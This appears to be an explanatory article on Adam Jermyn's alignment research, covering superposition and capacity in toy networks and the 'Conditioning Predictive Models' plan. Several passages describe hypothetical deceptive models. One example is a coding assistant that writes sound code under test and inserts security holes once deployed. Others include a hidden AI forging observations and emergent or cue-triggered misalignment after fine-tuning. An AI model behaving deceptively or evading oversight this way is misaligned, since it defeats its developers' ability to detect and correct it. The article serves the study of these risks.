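# Adam Jermyn's alignment work: predictive models, superposition and interpretability at Anthropic

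## From astrophysics to AI safety, and the terms his work uses

Adam Jermyn is an astrophysicist who moved into AI safety in 2022 and joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in early 2023. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Jermyn works on alignment, the part of the field concerned with getting such systems to do what people intend. He has written about how to get useful work safely out of a model that only makes predictions, why single neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, and how researchers might read a model's internals closely enough to catch it deceiving them. He wrote short forum posts under his own name, but most of his larger pieces were written with others. Some papers have a handful of co-authors, and some from his time at Anthropic have around twenty authors.

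### From stars to neural networks

Jermyn earned a physics degree at Caltech in 2015 and a doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge in 2018, then spent a year as a postdoctoral scholar at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. From 2019 to 2022 he was a research fellow in astrophysics at the Flatiron Institute. According to his Simons Foundation staff profile, he worked there on computational tools for stellar evolution, the lives of stars inside the disks of active galactic nuclei, and the effects of convection and turbulence in stars. After Flatiron he worked for some months as an independent researcher in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

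Jermyn's careers in astrophysics and AI safety overlapped, at least formally. He was posting about AI safety by June 2022, and that October *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) still gave his affiliation as Flatiron. He almost certainly joined Anthropic between January and May 2023. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper of 5 January, listed him as an independent researcher. Two weeks later, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) marked Evan Hubinger as Anthropic staff but gave no affiliation for Jermyn. By May he had co-written a research note in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team. That October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper, listed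 him as one of five core contributors.

The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD*, an undated profile of a former fellow, gives his formal title as Member of Technical Staff, which says little about his place on the team. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024 lists him among the five people who wrote a note on the team's priorities. The same five are listed on a note about hiring in the April 2024 issue, when the team had 17 people. In that issue he and Chris Olah, a founder of this style of research, also announced a working group on network designs that would be easier to interpret. He seems to have had some part in steering the team by its second year of rapid growth, though neither issue specifies who was in charge of what.

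Jermyn writes on his personal website that he moved to AI safety because he thinks "advanced AI will be a transformative technology soon" and wants the transformation to go well. He lists his interests as inner alignment and interpretability, but gives no timeline or estimate of the danger. The text doesn't mention Anthropic and probably dates from his time as an independent researcher.

It is harder to tell from his own words whether physics shaped how he works on AI. The Hertz Foundation quotes him on how the variety of the world "comes from the steady operation of simple rules", and describes his research across several sciences as a study of scaling relations and of complexity in otherwise simple systems. He was talking about his scientific work in general and did not apply the remark to neural networks. But in most of his technical work in 2022 he took a similar approach, choosing a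 network small enough to solve or examine completely and looking for the rule that governs it. An experiment from the end of that year, described below, is an especially clear example.

### The forum posts, 2022 to 2025

Jermyn published much of his early alignment work on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers post drafts and discuss them in the comments. He was publishing by 29 June 2022, when *Latent Adversarial Training* proposed a way to bring out bad behaviour during training. His LessWrong author page lists ten posts between 21 July and 30 November 2022, seven of them his alone. The solo posts include two on conditioning, from July and August. Two others, "It matters when the first sharp left turn happens" and "Smoke without fire is scary", discuss what the first signs of dangerous AI systems might be, and appeared within a week of each other around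 the start of October.

In October Jermyn turned to small networks and began writing with co-authors. Buck Shlegeris and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, presented the capacity paper with him on the forum. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, followed in November, as did a piece with Shlegeris on learning curves. Nicholas Schiefer already worked at Anthropic, so Jermyn was writing with the company's staff before he joined it. His post of 2 November, "Humans do acausal coordination all the time", is separate from these lines of work. It is about people who act in concert without any of them influencing the others, for instance because each expects the rest to reason the same way.

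He co-wrote eight more posts between 15 January and 10 February 2023. The first, with Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, was about AI systems that only answer questions. The other seven were the instalments of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which he wrote with Hubinger, Treutlein, Hudson and Kate Woolverton.

He then posted nothing for 25 months, until March 2025, when he shared two pieces of team research. One was a study of hidden objectives in language models, credited to nineteen people. The other, "Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model", linked to work on Anthropic's site.

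The gap begins at about the time he changed jobs, and it mostly reflects a change in where he published. He is listed first on five notes in the January 2024 bulletin alone. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. His forum posts had roughly the same status, but they were often one person's argument, while the notes report what a group had tried. The evidence for his personal views on alignment strategy therefore comes mostly from 2022 and the first weeks of 2023.

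### Features, neurons and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, using weights set by training, and outputs a number called its activation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the colour red and a left-facing curve as examples of features in a network that classifies photographs. It isn't always clear what counts as a feature, as Scherlis and colleagues admit. Toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data, are appealing partly because the experimenter makes up the features and so knows exactly what they are.

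A neuron that fires only for red is *monosemantic*. One that fires for both red and left-facing curves is *polysemantic*, and its firing alone doesn't show which of the two was in the picture. To measure the difference, Jermyn and colleagues feed the network each feature by itself, then divide the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds only to red scores 1, and one that responds equally to red and to curves scores 1/2. They count a neuron as monosemantic above 0.999, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

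The activations of a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron, and a feature is usually a direction in that space. Scherlis and colleagues use the case of two neurons, where the space is a plane, to illustrate two ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In one, two features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons' axes, so each neuron responds partly to both. This case is fairly benign, because rotating the axes can separate the features again.

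The other case is *superposition*: the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, and it does so by giving them directions that are not at right angles. No turn of the axes can undo this. Take three features in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart:

- feature A points along (1, 0)
- feature B points along (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature C points along (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network can measure how strongly a feature is present by how far the activation point lies along that feature's arrow. Suppose only A is present, at strength 1. The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are both −1/2. These two false readings are called *interference*. Many networks apply a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Here that rule removes the interference, so the three features fit into two dimensions without error.

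Superposition causes errors when features occur together. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation point is the sum of their arrows, and the reading for each is 1/2 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well for features rare enough to seldom coincide, but poorly for common ones.

*Capacity* measures how much of a dimension each feature gets. Write w for a feature's arrow. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i as

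C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the dot product w_i · w_j measures how far two arrows overlap, and the sum runs over all the features, i included. A feature at right angles to every other has capacity 1. In the example each feature overlaps with the other two by −1/2, so its capacity is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. In general the total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so once a layer is full, more capacity for one feature means less for another.

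Trained networks form patterns like this. Henighan and colleagues trained small networks to compress 10,000 features into two dimensions and then reconstruct the input. With plenty of data, the networks kept five features, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. When they had only a few training examples, they stored the individual examples in a polygon instead, in effect memorising them.

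The Anthropic team had invited outside researchers to comment, and Jermyn repeated part of the study and found the same overall pattern. But his networks switched from examples to features at around 20,000 training examples, against 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the team could explain the difference. He also asked the team what sets the switching point. One of their two guesses was that a training penalty on large weights limits how many examples a network can store. Jermyn varied the penalty, and the switching point did not change.

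The other guess was that a network has to meet each feature several times, in different combinations, before it can tell the features apart. To test this, he trained networks on features of very different rarity, then plotted the results against the expected number of times a feature appeared in the data instead of the size of the dataset. The separate curves then jumped at the same place, at roughly ten appearances. Physicists often look for a quantity that makes separate curves line up, and he had studied scaling relations of this kind before. The curves matched less well in networks with more dimensions, and he wrote that there might be more going on.

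### Prediction, alignment and deception

The remaining terms describe a network from the outside, by what it is trying to do, if anything. A *predictive model*, as Hubinger and colleagues use the phrase, predicts what will be observed in the world, given what it has been shown. They illustrate this with an example from earlier work, in which a model predicts camera footage of a vault that holds a diamond. If the model predicts that a thief will take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens to keep the picture the same, then the correct prediction for the footage is a picture of a diamond. Someone relying on that footage would wrongly believe the diamond was still in the vault.

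For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. The model predicts what text this process would produce, whether or not the text is true.

*Conditioning* restricts the predictions to cases in which some stated observation holds. People usually do this with a prompt, but fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples or rewards, also works. A condition also changes what the model infers about the past. If someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday. The inference depends on the information the model already has. In another example, the observation is that Hubinger is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while one with the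 information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. The person who writes the prompt chooses only the observation, and the predictions depend on whichever explanation the model rates most likely.

A plan to use such a model can fail in two ways, usually called failures of *outer* and *inner alignment*. In most writing on the subject, outer alignment means that the goal set in training is a good one, and inner alignment means that the trained model has adopted that goal. For predictive models, the outer alignment question is whether a true predictor is safe to use. It might not be. If asked for a brilliant research paper from the future, it could correctly predict that a hostile AI would be the author, and write what that AI would write. The inner alignment question is whether training produced a predictor at all. Hubinger and colleagues list other things that might produce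 the same fluent text, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent whose goal is to maximise its accuracy over the long run. On his website, Jermyn describes inner alignment more loosely as the question of how to ensure that an AI does what we ask.

That list also includes the possibility that worries safety researchers most, a *deceptive model*. In this narrower sense of the word, a deceptive model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later, when it believes that training is over. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood from its training data is mistaken, not deceptive. A deceptive coding assistant, for example, might write sound code whenever it suspects a test, then insert a security hole once it is sure that the customer is real. No ordinary test would tell it apart from an honest assistant. *Latent Adversarial Training* addresses this problem, starting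 from the idea of tricking the model into thinking that it has already been deployed, so that it reveals its deception while its developers can still retrain it.

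## Getting safe work out of a model that only predicts

In the summer of 2022, Jermyn began with an idealised case, a language model that predicts text very well whatever observations people put in its prompt. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), a forum post that grew out of discussions with Hubinger, he thought people could probably use such a model to make progress on AI safety. He and his co-authors later called this kind of model a "predictive model" instead of a "generative model".

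### Alice, and a textbook from the year 4000

Jermyn's running example is a prompt that introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, and opens an interview with her. The model writes good answers for Alice, but several different characters could give them. Alice might be a real expert who wants to help, an overconfident human who happened to do well on a test, or an AI that cares only about making paperclips and is pretending to help until it can take over. Adding that Alice has proved 132 theorems makes the overconfident human less likely, but does little to rule out the AI, which could also prove theorems.

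For that case Jermyn proposed *honeypots*, prompts that describe a world with an opportunity only a hostile AI would take. In one version, the leaders of a desperate country have promised their weapons and factories to any superhuman AI that helps them destroy an enemy, at great cost to their own people. The user then asks the model what people in that world see next. If Alice has accepted the offer, she is misaligned. Jermyn kept the stories short because every extra detail gave Alice another chance to notice the world was invented. But a patient Alice could still pass by nudging human culture towards making paperclips over a million years, so gently that each step looked like people's own choice. He called this the core problem and had no honeypot that solved it.

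In his other approach, *Patient Research*, the model has to write a textbook as human researchers would, rather than as an AI character. In the prompt, humanity bans machine learning research in the year 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors and spends 2% of GDP on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers publish the textbook, which solves alignment and includes machine-checked proofs.

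A commenter objected that this history is so strange that a secret AI takeover might be a likelier explanation for it. The AI could be faking two thousand years of research in the hope that someone would simulate its world and copy its work into ours. In a follow-up that July, Jermyn treated this as one of the two main ways the plan could fail. The other was asking about a future so distant that somebody would probably have built a dangerous AI by then.

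The follow-up also dropped the assumption of a perfect model. A model trained on real history might handle an invented past badly, for example by putting aeroplanes in a world that never industrialised. Jermyn therefore restricted the conditions to events after the end of the training data. He also ruled out scenarios in which the simulated researchers consult the model, because it would then be predicting its own predictions.

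These rules exclude the textbook. He suggested instead asking for the next five years of the Alignment Forum ("Generate"), for the same five years with researchers working on problems the user has picked ("Direct"), and for what those researchers wished they had done instead ("Ask"). Running many of these predictions in parallel could cover a broad problem. This helps less with a deep problem, where each result builds on the last, because a longer prediction gives a dangerous AI more time to appear. To allow longer predictions, the user could condition on something that slows AI development, such as a US ban on exporting designs for machine learning chips. It would be safe to add odder conditions, like the rise of a religion that sees dignity only in human work, only after that. If the odder conditions came first, so many strange social changes would themselves be evidence of a hidden AI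 arranging them.

Treutlein, later a co-author, doubted that this could compete, because someone would probably build a catastrophic AI before a model could predict a thousand years of alternative history. Jermyn replied that generative models were far ahead of other kinds of AI, so the catastrophic system would probably be one of them. He conceded that it might still arrive before a model that could do such long simulations.

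### Fine-tuning as evidence

A prompt can only fix particular words. It can't directly demand "text that readers will rate as positive" or "text that contains a valid chess game". In August 2022 Jermyn argued that fine-tuning can impose such conditions, building on a mathematical result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley. The developer gives each text x a reward r(x) and trains the model to earn high rewards. A *KL penalty* (short for Kullback–Leibler) meanwhile charges the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If training reaches its optimum, the new probabilities are

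π′(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here π(x) is the probability the original model gave the text, and β is the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, with the original model's probabilities as the starting beliefs and the reward as the evidence.

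In a made-up example, a model writes gloomy text 90% of the time and cheerful text 10% of the time, and the developer sets a reward of 2.2 for cheerful text and 0 for gloomy. With β = 1, the odds of cheerful text are multiplied by exp(2.2), or about 9, which makes the two kinds equally likely. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 81, and 90% of the output is cheerful. As the penalty weakens, the reward acts more like a fact known with certainty.

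The formula gives the new probability of each text but doesn't explain why it changed. In Jermyn's example, a model rewarded for positive sentiment could predict either a world in which people are kinder or one in which the law restricts what people may write. Both predictions produce cheerful text in training. In a new situation, a model predicting the kinder world might describe strangers who help each other, while one predicting the censored world might describe strangers who trust nobody. Jermyn considered this ambiguity very dangerous and had no method for controlling it.

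Hubinger and colleagues took up the idea more cautiously in 2023, focusing on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings supply the reward. Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, which they called plausible but uncertain, is that a model trained this way still predicts, but under some new condition. In practice, developers often stop training before the optimum, and tuned models tend to settle into a narrow range of answers, which one would not expect from the formula.

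### Why improbable requests are dangerous

A user can condition the model only on what its "camera" could record. A prompt can therefore include a newspaper report that nobody has built a superhuman AI, but it can't establish that the report is true, because an AI that controlled the newspapers could have planted it.

Suppose someone asks the model for a complete solution to the alignment problem, published next year. To predict that document well, the model has to account for the different ways it could have been written. Human researchers might write it, but they are very unlikely to do so within a year. A hostile AI might also already exist in secret and publish a false solution to manipulate readers. That is unlikely too, but such an AI could produce a convincing document at any time. The more remarkable the requested work, the less likely it is that humans wrote it and the more likely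 it is that an AI did. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game suggested exceptional human players in 1990 and a computer by 2022.

The effect is easy to calculate. The numbers here are invented. Say the model gives a probability of 0.1% to a hidden AI able to fake any observation, and let h be the probability that humans would produce the requested output in a world without one. Then the probability that the AI is the author is

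0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × h)

| Chance that humans would produce the output (h) | Chance that the hidden AI is the author |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and colleagues (2022) state the rule in terms of odds, so that a condition with probability x multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 1/x. Their figures are pessimistic because they assume the AI is a perfect forger. But the predictive model could be dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent, because its best guess at what a hostile superintelligence would write could already do harm, as could advice from a person trying to imitate one.

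The same calculations also show why the plan is appealing. In the 1% row, the user gets a genuine human solution 91% of the time, even though real researchers had only a 1% chance of finding one. Lucassen and colleagues conclude that when success is unlikely, asking the model is better than attempting the problem in reality, as long as the model's starting probability for a hidden AI is below about one half. But they count failing to solve alignment in time as a total loss, the same as being manipulated. Anyone who sees other routes to safety should find a 9% chance of following a hostile AI's advice much harder to accept.

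### What the remedies can change

Some of the paper's remedies make the request less improbable. Hubinger and colleagues' simplest advice is to ask for no more than the model can actually do, because asking for more adds danger without improving the answer. A user could also split a large problem into modest requests and run them in parallel, but the risks add up across runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of a hostile author, the user should expect about one hostile author per hundred runs. The user also can't feed each answer into the next request to get a longer chain of research, because a year's work appearing overnight is even less probable than the same work done over a year.

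To reduce the risk from a hostile AI, the user might also condition on a disaster that destroys chip factories, or even on a nuclear war that leaves some safety researchers alive to carry on. Such events make it harder for anyone to build a dangerous AI later in the predicted world, but they do nothing about one that already exists. The risk therefore can't fall below the probability that one already exists. Training only on older data lowers that probability, because a hidden superintelligence was less plausible then, but it means discarding much of the data. The user could instead train the model on all the data and ask it about an altered past. But a model with data up to 2022 has ample evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020, and it might treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign of manipulation.

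Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns to predict only human-written text. A few missed documents would spoil this, and a hostile AI could get humans to write what it wanted.

The user might instead accept an AI author and try to make it harmless. One option is to take only machine-checkable proofs, but few useful answers come in that form. Another is to condition the model on a world where developers build AI by careful methods, so that the author is probably friendly. That requires a good idea of which methods work, and a user who had that could use those methods directly.

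Hubinger and colleagues accepted that none of these methods works at every level of ability. At best, careful conditioning can get a model to produce what some group of very capable people could produce in perhaps five years under perfect conditions. An AI is almost the only possible author of anything beyond that. They hoped to use models below this limit to help align the ones above it.

### Predictions that change the world

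Even without a hostile AI, a forecast can alter what it forecasts. Jermyn, Hudson and Treutlein examined this in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023); an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If investors trust an oracle and it predicts a fall in share prices, they sell and prices fall. If it had predicted a rise, they would have bought and prices would have risen. A forecast that comes true once people act on it is a *fixed point*. When there are several, a system that maximised its accuracy would choose whichever made the world most predictable. That could be a forecast that leads to people's deaths, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Training on historical data doesn't settle whether a model will behave this way, because its own forecasts never influenced that data.

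The three researchers wanted oracles that ignore the effects of their own answers. One proposal is to hide a small random share of the answers until the event is over and train only on those, so that the oracle learns to predict as if nobody will read its forecast. This can fail when there are two such oracles. If OpenAI and DeepMind each ask one about semiconductor prices, each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's published forecast, so together they can still reach a fixed point. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI at all, friendly or not. That condition is less probable, which adds risk.

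Hubinger and colleagues had no way to prevent *anthropic capture* through conditioning. The name refers to anthropic reasoning, which is about what observers can infer from their own existence, not to the company. A model might assign substantial probability to its training data coming from a simulation. A future AI that ran many such simulations could then steer the model's predictions by changing what happens in them. No prompt rules this out, because the simulation could contain the same observations. The researchers wanted a model that treats its data as the output of a particular physical process, such as certain websites over certain years, and they expected to need interpretability to confirm that they had one.

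### Is prediction an easy goal to instil?

The paper's case for predictive models depends on its claim that they pose the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of. Any capable model has to represent the world in detail, and once it does, the goal "predict the next observation" takes little extra to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal. A deceptive model can have a simple goal of its own and work out what its trainers want as it goes along. If training favours simple solutions, a deceptive model has a large advantage over a model with a complicated goal, but perhaps none over a predictive one. Training also scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't directly reward long-term planning.

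This argument depends on relative complexity, which Hubinger and colleagues did not measure. They note that a predictor needs the right camera as well as the right goal, so a deceptive model might turn out simpler once the camera's complexity is included. A model also needs some machinery for long-term planning to predict people, and further training could turn that machinery to the model's own ends. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor may be a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than rules of thumb. A commenter replied that developers fit models to past observations rather than giving a boxed-in agent the task of predicting. That reply describes the training method correctly but doesn't settle what sort of model the training produces.

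The plan also has practical drawbacks. A model that predicts a helpful human will say it is human when asked, which an honest assistant shouldn't do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting people who pretend to be AIs, or having another model rewrite the answers. In step-by-step reasoning, the model would have to break problems down as a person would, even where its own strengths differ, which they consider a serious handicap. Carelessness could also make the plan fail, since a team member might ask about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity and read something a hostile AI had written. The most modest use they describe, and the most convincing, is a model that predicts one researcher, well rested and in a good mood, day after day.

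Few people took up the plan. A year later, Hudson reported in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that there had been little discussion of it and that even the people who wrote the paper had mostly moved on, though Hudson still thought the case was as strong as ever. A critic in the comments replied that conditioning beats ordinary RLHF only if developers understand which condition they have imposed. If they just try prompts until the answers look good, they are selecting on results, as reinforcement learning does. Hudson largely agreed about current models but expected more powerful ones to arrive anyway, with the problems of faked observations and self-fulfilling forecasts. The critic responded that if ordinary training could make a future GPT-6 speed up safety research tenfold, careful conditioning might have to wait for GPT-8 to do the same, and GPT-8 would be much more dangerous.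 Hudson's expectation that more powerful models will arrive anyway is a good reason to study these dangers, but it doesn't answer the critic's objection to using the plan to get work done.

### How fine-tuned models have generalised

Later experiments bear on Jermyn's warning that a model can interpret the same reward in several ways. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations, where it may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. This is roughly what we would expect if the model treated the examples as evidence about the kind of character it was predicting. In the original experiments, the bad behaviour did not spread when the user in the training examples asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes, which suggests that the harmless explanation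 led the model to predict a harmless character.

That result raised hopes for *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add a line to the training prompts stating that the bad behaviour is acceptable. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the bad character often survives this treatment and reappears when a prompt contains a cue. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

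They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. It was 22.3% even when the code made up only a fifth of the mix. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not remove the effect. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples also misbehaved when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

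Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", or context-dependent characters. This fits the idea of an assistant as a character the model predicts. It also makes Jermyn's worry concrete, since the developers of these models would have misjudged the condition they imposed. It fits less well with the paper's picture of careful inference about the world. After inoculation, prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could set off the bad behaviour if they had a similar form. A predictor that weighed evidence sensibly should respond to what a sentence means, but these models seem to have learned to respond partly to its wording.

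It is harder to judge how far reinforcement learning has moved current models away from prediction. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues could argue that fine-tuning mostly drew out existing abilities, since pre-training used the vast majority of the computing power. Labs have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a model for success even if no human would have written the same thing. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised examples, so their results are only indirect evidence about this kind of training. Misalignment was usually lower when a model trained on its own outputs or on written-out reasoning, both of which are closer to how labs do reinforcement learning, but it did not disappear. For a heavily trained assistant, "predictive model" is best treated as a hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues proposed testing it by looking for prompts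 that get the original model to do each thing the tuned model can do. Abilities that no prompt can draw out would suggest that the training did more than add a condition.

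## Why neurons mix features, and whether training can prevent it

Researchers may never be able to tell from a model's answers to prompts whether it is a predictor, because a deceptive model could give the same answers. They would probably have to look inside the model, which polysemantic neurons make harder. These neurons respond to more than one feature, so their firing is ambiguous. In the autumn of 2022, Jermyn worked on why training produces such neurons and whether training differently could prevent them.

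The starting point was Anthropic's toy-model paper from that September, in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. With rarer features, they stored extra ones in superposition, often in regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The switch between these outcomes was often abrupt. Small networks could even compute the absolute values of features stored this way. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

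In forum comments, Jermyn argued that toy models still offered plenty of easy progress and that at least some of the lessons would generalise. One of his examples was how networks trade interference against capacity. He also said that a big part of his agenda was studying how the biases of the training process, and the path it happens to take, affect polysemanticity.

One critic complained that Elhage and colleagues' count of "features per dimension" in their toy model would change if someone doubled all the weights, even though a classifier would still make the same decisions. Jermyn replied that doubling the weights would change the toy model's output, because it used the same weights to compress the features and to recover them. He agreed that the measure would fail in other models.

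### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues treat superposition as an allocation problem, in which a layer with D dimensions has D units of capacity to divide among features. Their measure of capacity also has a statistical meaning. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, feature i's capacity C_i is the share of the variance in its reading that comes from feature i itself, rather than from interference by other features.

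Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its error. If a little more capacity for feature A would reduce the loss more than the same amount for feature B would, then moving capacity from B to A improves the network. This remains true until the two reductions are equal, A has a whole dimension, or B has no capacity left. At the optimum, therefore, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every partly represented feature. It might reduce the loss more for a feature with a whole dimension, but that feature already has the maximum. For an ignored feature, the reduction would be too small to justify taking capacity from other features.

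Features share dimensions only if each extra bit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the last. If each extra bit helps more, a feature that already has more capacity than the others should get still more, and every feature ends up with a whole dimension or none.

To find out which applies, the paper solves a network whose neurons square their inputs. The network has to compute the sum of v_i x_i² over N features, where v_i is the importance of feature i, but it has only D neurons. Its average loss is

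(k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

Here w_i is feature i's arrow and n_i is its squared length. The *kurtosis* k is the average of x_i⁴ when x_i has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is high when a feature is usually absent but occasionally strong. The first sum is the error on relationships that exist. The second is the error from false relationships between pairs of features, which appear when their arrows overlap. Rare features raise k, which gives the first sum more weight, so representing more features becomes worth some overlap.

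The dividing line is k = 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. Below it, the D most important features get a whole dimension each and the network ignores the others. Above it, the best allocation is

C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any above 1 cut to 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to D.

Take six features, three dimensions and a kurtosis of 13. A feature has roughly this kurtosis if it is absent 86% of the time and otherwise takes values spread evenly around zero. The formula becomes C_i = 1.2 v_i/λ − 0.2. Five of the features have importance 1, and the importance of the first varies:

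| Importance of feature 1 | λ | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

Feature 1 shares dimensions with other features when its importance is between a quarter and twice theirs. Raising its importance from 2 to 3 doesn't change any feature's capacity, because feature 1 already has a whole dimension to itself. At an importance of 3, more capacity would reduce the loss at a rate of 18 per unit for feature 1 and 8 for the others, but feature 1 is already at its maximum. If the features were much rarer, feature 1 would share dimensions over a wider range of importance, from almost zero to 2.5.

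Simulations with other kinds of neuron also showed abrupt changes for common features and gradual ones for rare features, but the arrows were arranged differently. In Anthropic's network, features often came in opposite pairs, each with a capacity of 1/2. After a suitable rotation, one neuron can hold such a pair and nothing else. In the squaring network, all the features that share capacity are mixed together, and no rotation confines them to a few neurons each. The choice of architecture may therefore affect how badly neurons mix features, as well as whether they do.

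Jermyn developed the budgeting framework with Sachan and Shlegeris, and Scherlis worked out the geometry. The theory covers one layer and assumes that features occur independently, but in real text they often occur together. Some overlap between related features could even help.

In a solo post a month later, *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, Jermyn (2022) asked how a network should arrange its features. A *tegum product* divides the features into groups and gives each group its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others. In the comments, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave the example of a network that could spread 1,000 features over 100 dimensions, or put 500 in the first 50 and 500 in the rest. Splitting them removes the interference between half of the pairs but crowds the features within each group. Jermyn argued that the better choice depends on the loss. One large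 space is best if the loss depends mainly on the worst overlaps, and many small groups are best if the number of overlaps matters more. Nanda objected that feature directions can be at right angles without forming separate groups, as with eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane. Jermyn conceded the point and said some other arrangement might do better. Another reader, Aryan Bhatt, found an error in the algebra. While fixing it, Jermyn discovered that his formula for how tightly directions can pack was too simple, so he redid the calculation numerically and found that his main conclusion still held. A later post, *Alternative Models of Superposition*, also found that the loss matters a lot. With a loss that counts only errors on active features, dozens of features fit into two dimensions, without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

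### Choosing the cleaner solution

The capacity paper works out the best solution for a network, but training may be able to reach several equally good ones. Jermyn and colleagues tested whether some of these have neurons that mix fewer features, and whether training can be steered towards those solutions. Jermyn designed the network, ran the main experiments and did most of the writing.

The experiments use 512 artificial features. Each appears in one example out of 64, so about eight are active at once. A fixed random formula compresses the 512 feature strengths into 64 numbers, which are the network's input. The network has 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features. In the main task, it has to recover the original 512 strengths. In the second, it has to predict the output of a different random formula applied to the same features. In the third, the input encodes the difference between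 two sets of features, and the network has to output the absolute value of each difference. A neuron counts as monosemantic if it scores above the 0.999 cut-off.

In the main task, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but differed greatly in how their neurons represented features, so the loss alone doesn't show how easy a network is to interpret. At low rates, many neurons fired for most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

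The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative *biases*. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a negative one keeps the neuron from firing until the input is strong enough, which filters out weak false signals caused by interference. Jermyn therefore started training with the biases at about −1. No neuron fires at that level, and the network can't learn if none do, so he made the biases drift slowly towards zero until some neurons began to fire. He switched the drift off for the second half of training. The method gave highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate he tried, with about the same loss. Over a range of feature frequencies, starting with sufficiently negative biases produced between 0.6 and 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. The more usual method, a penalty on neuron activity, worked about as well.

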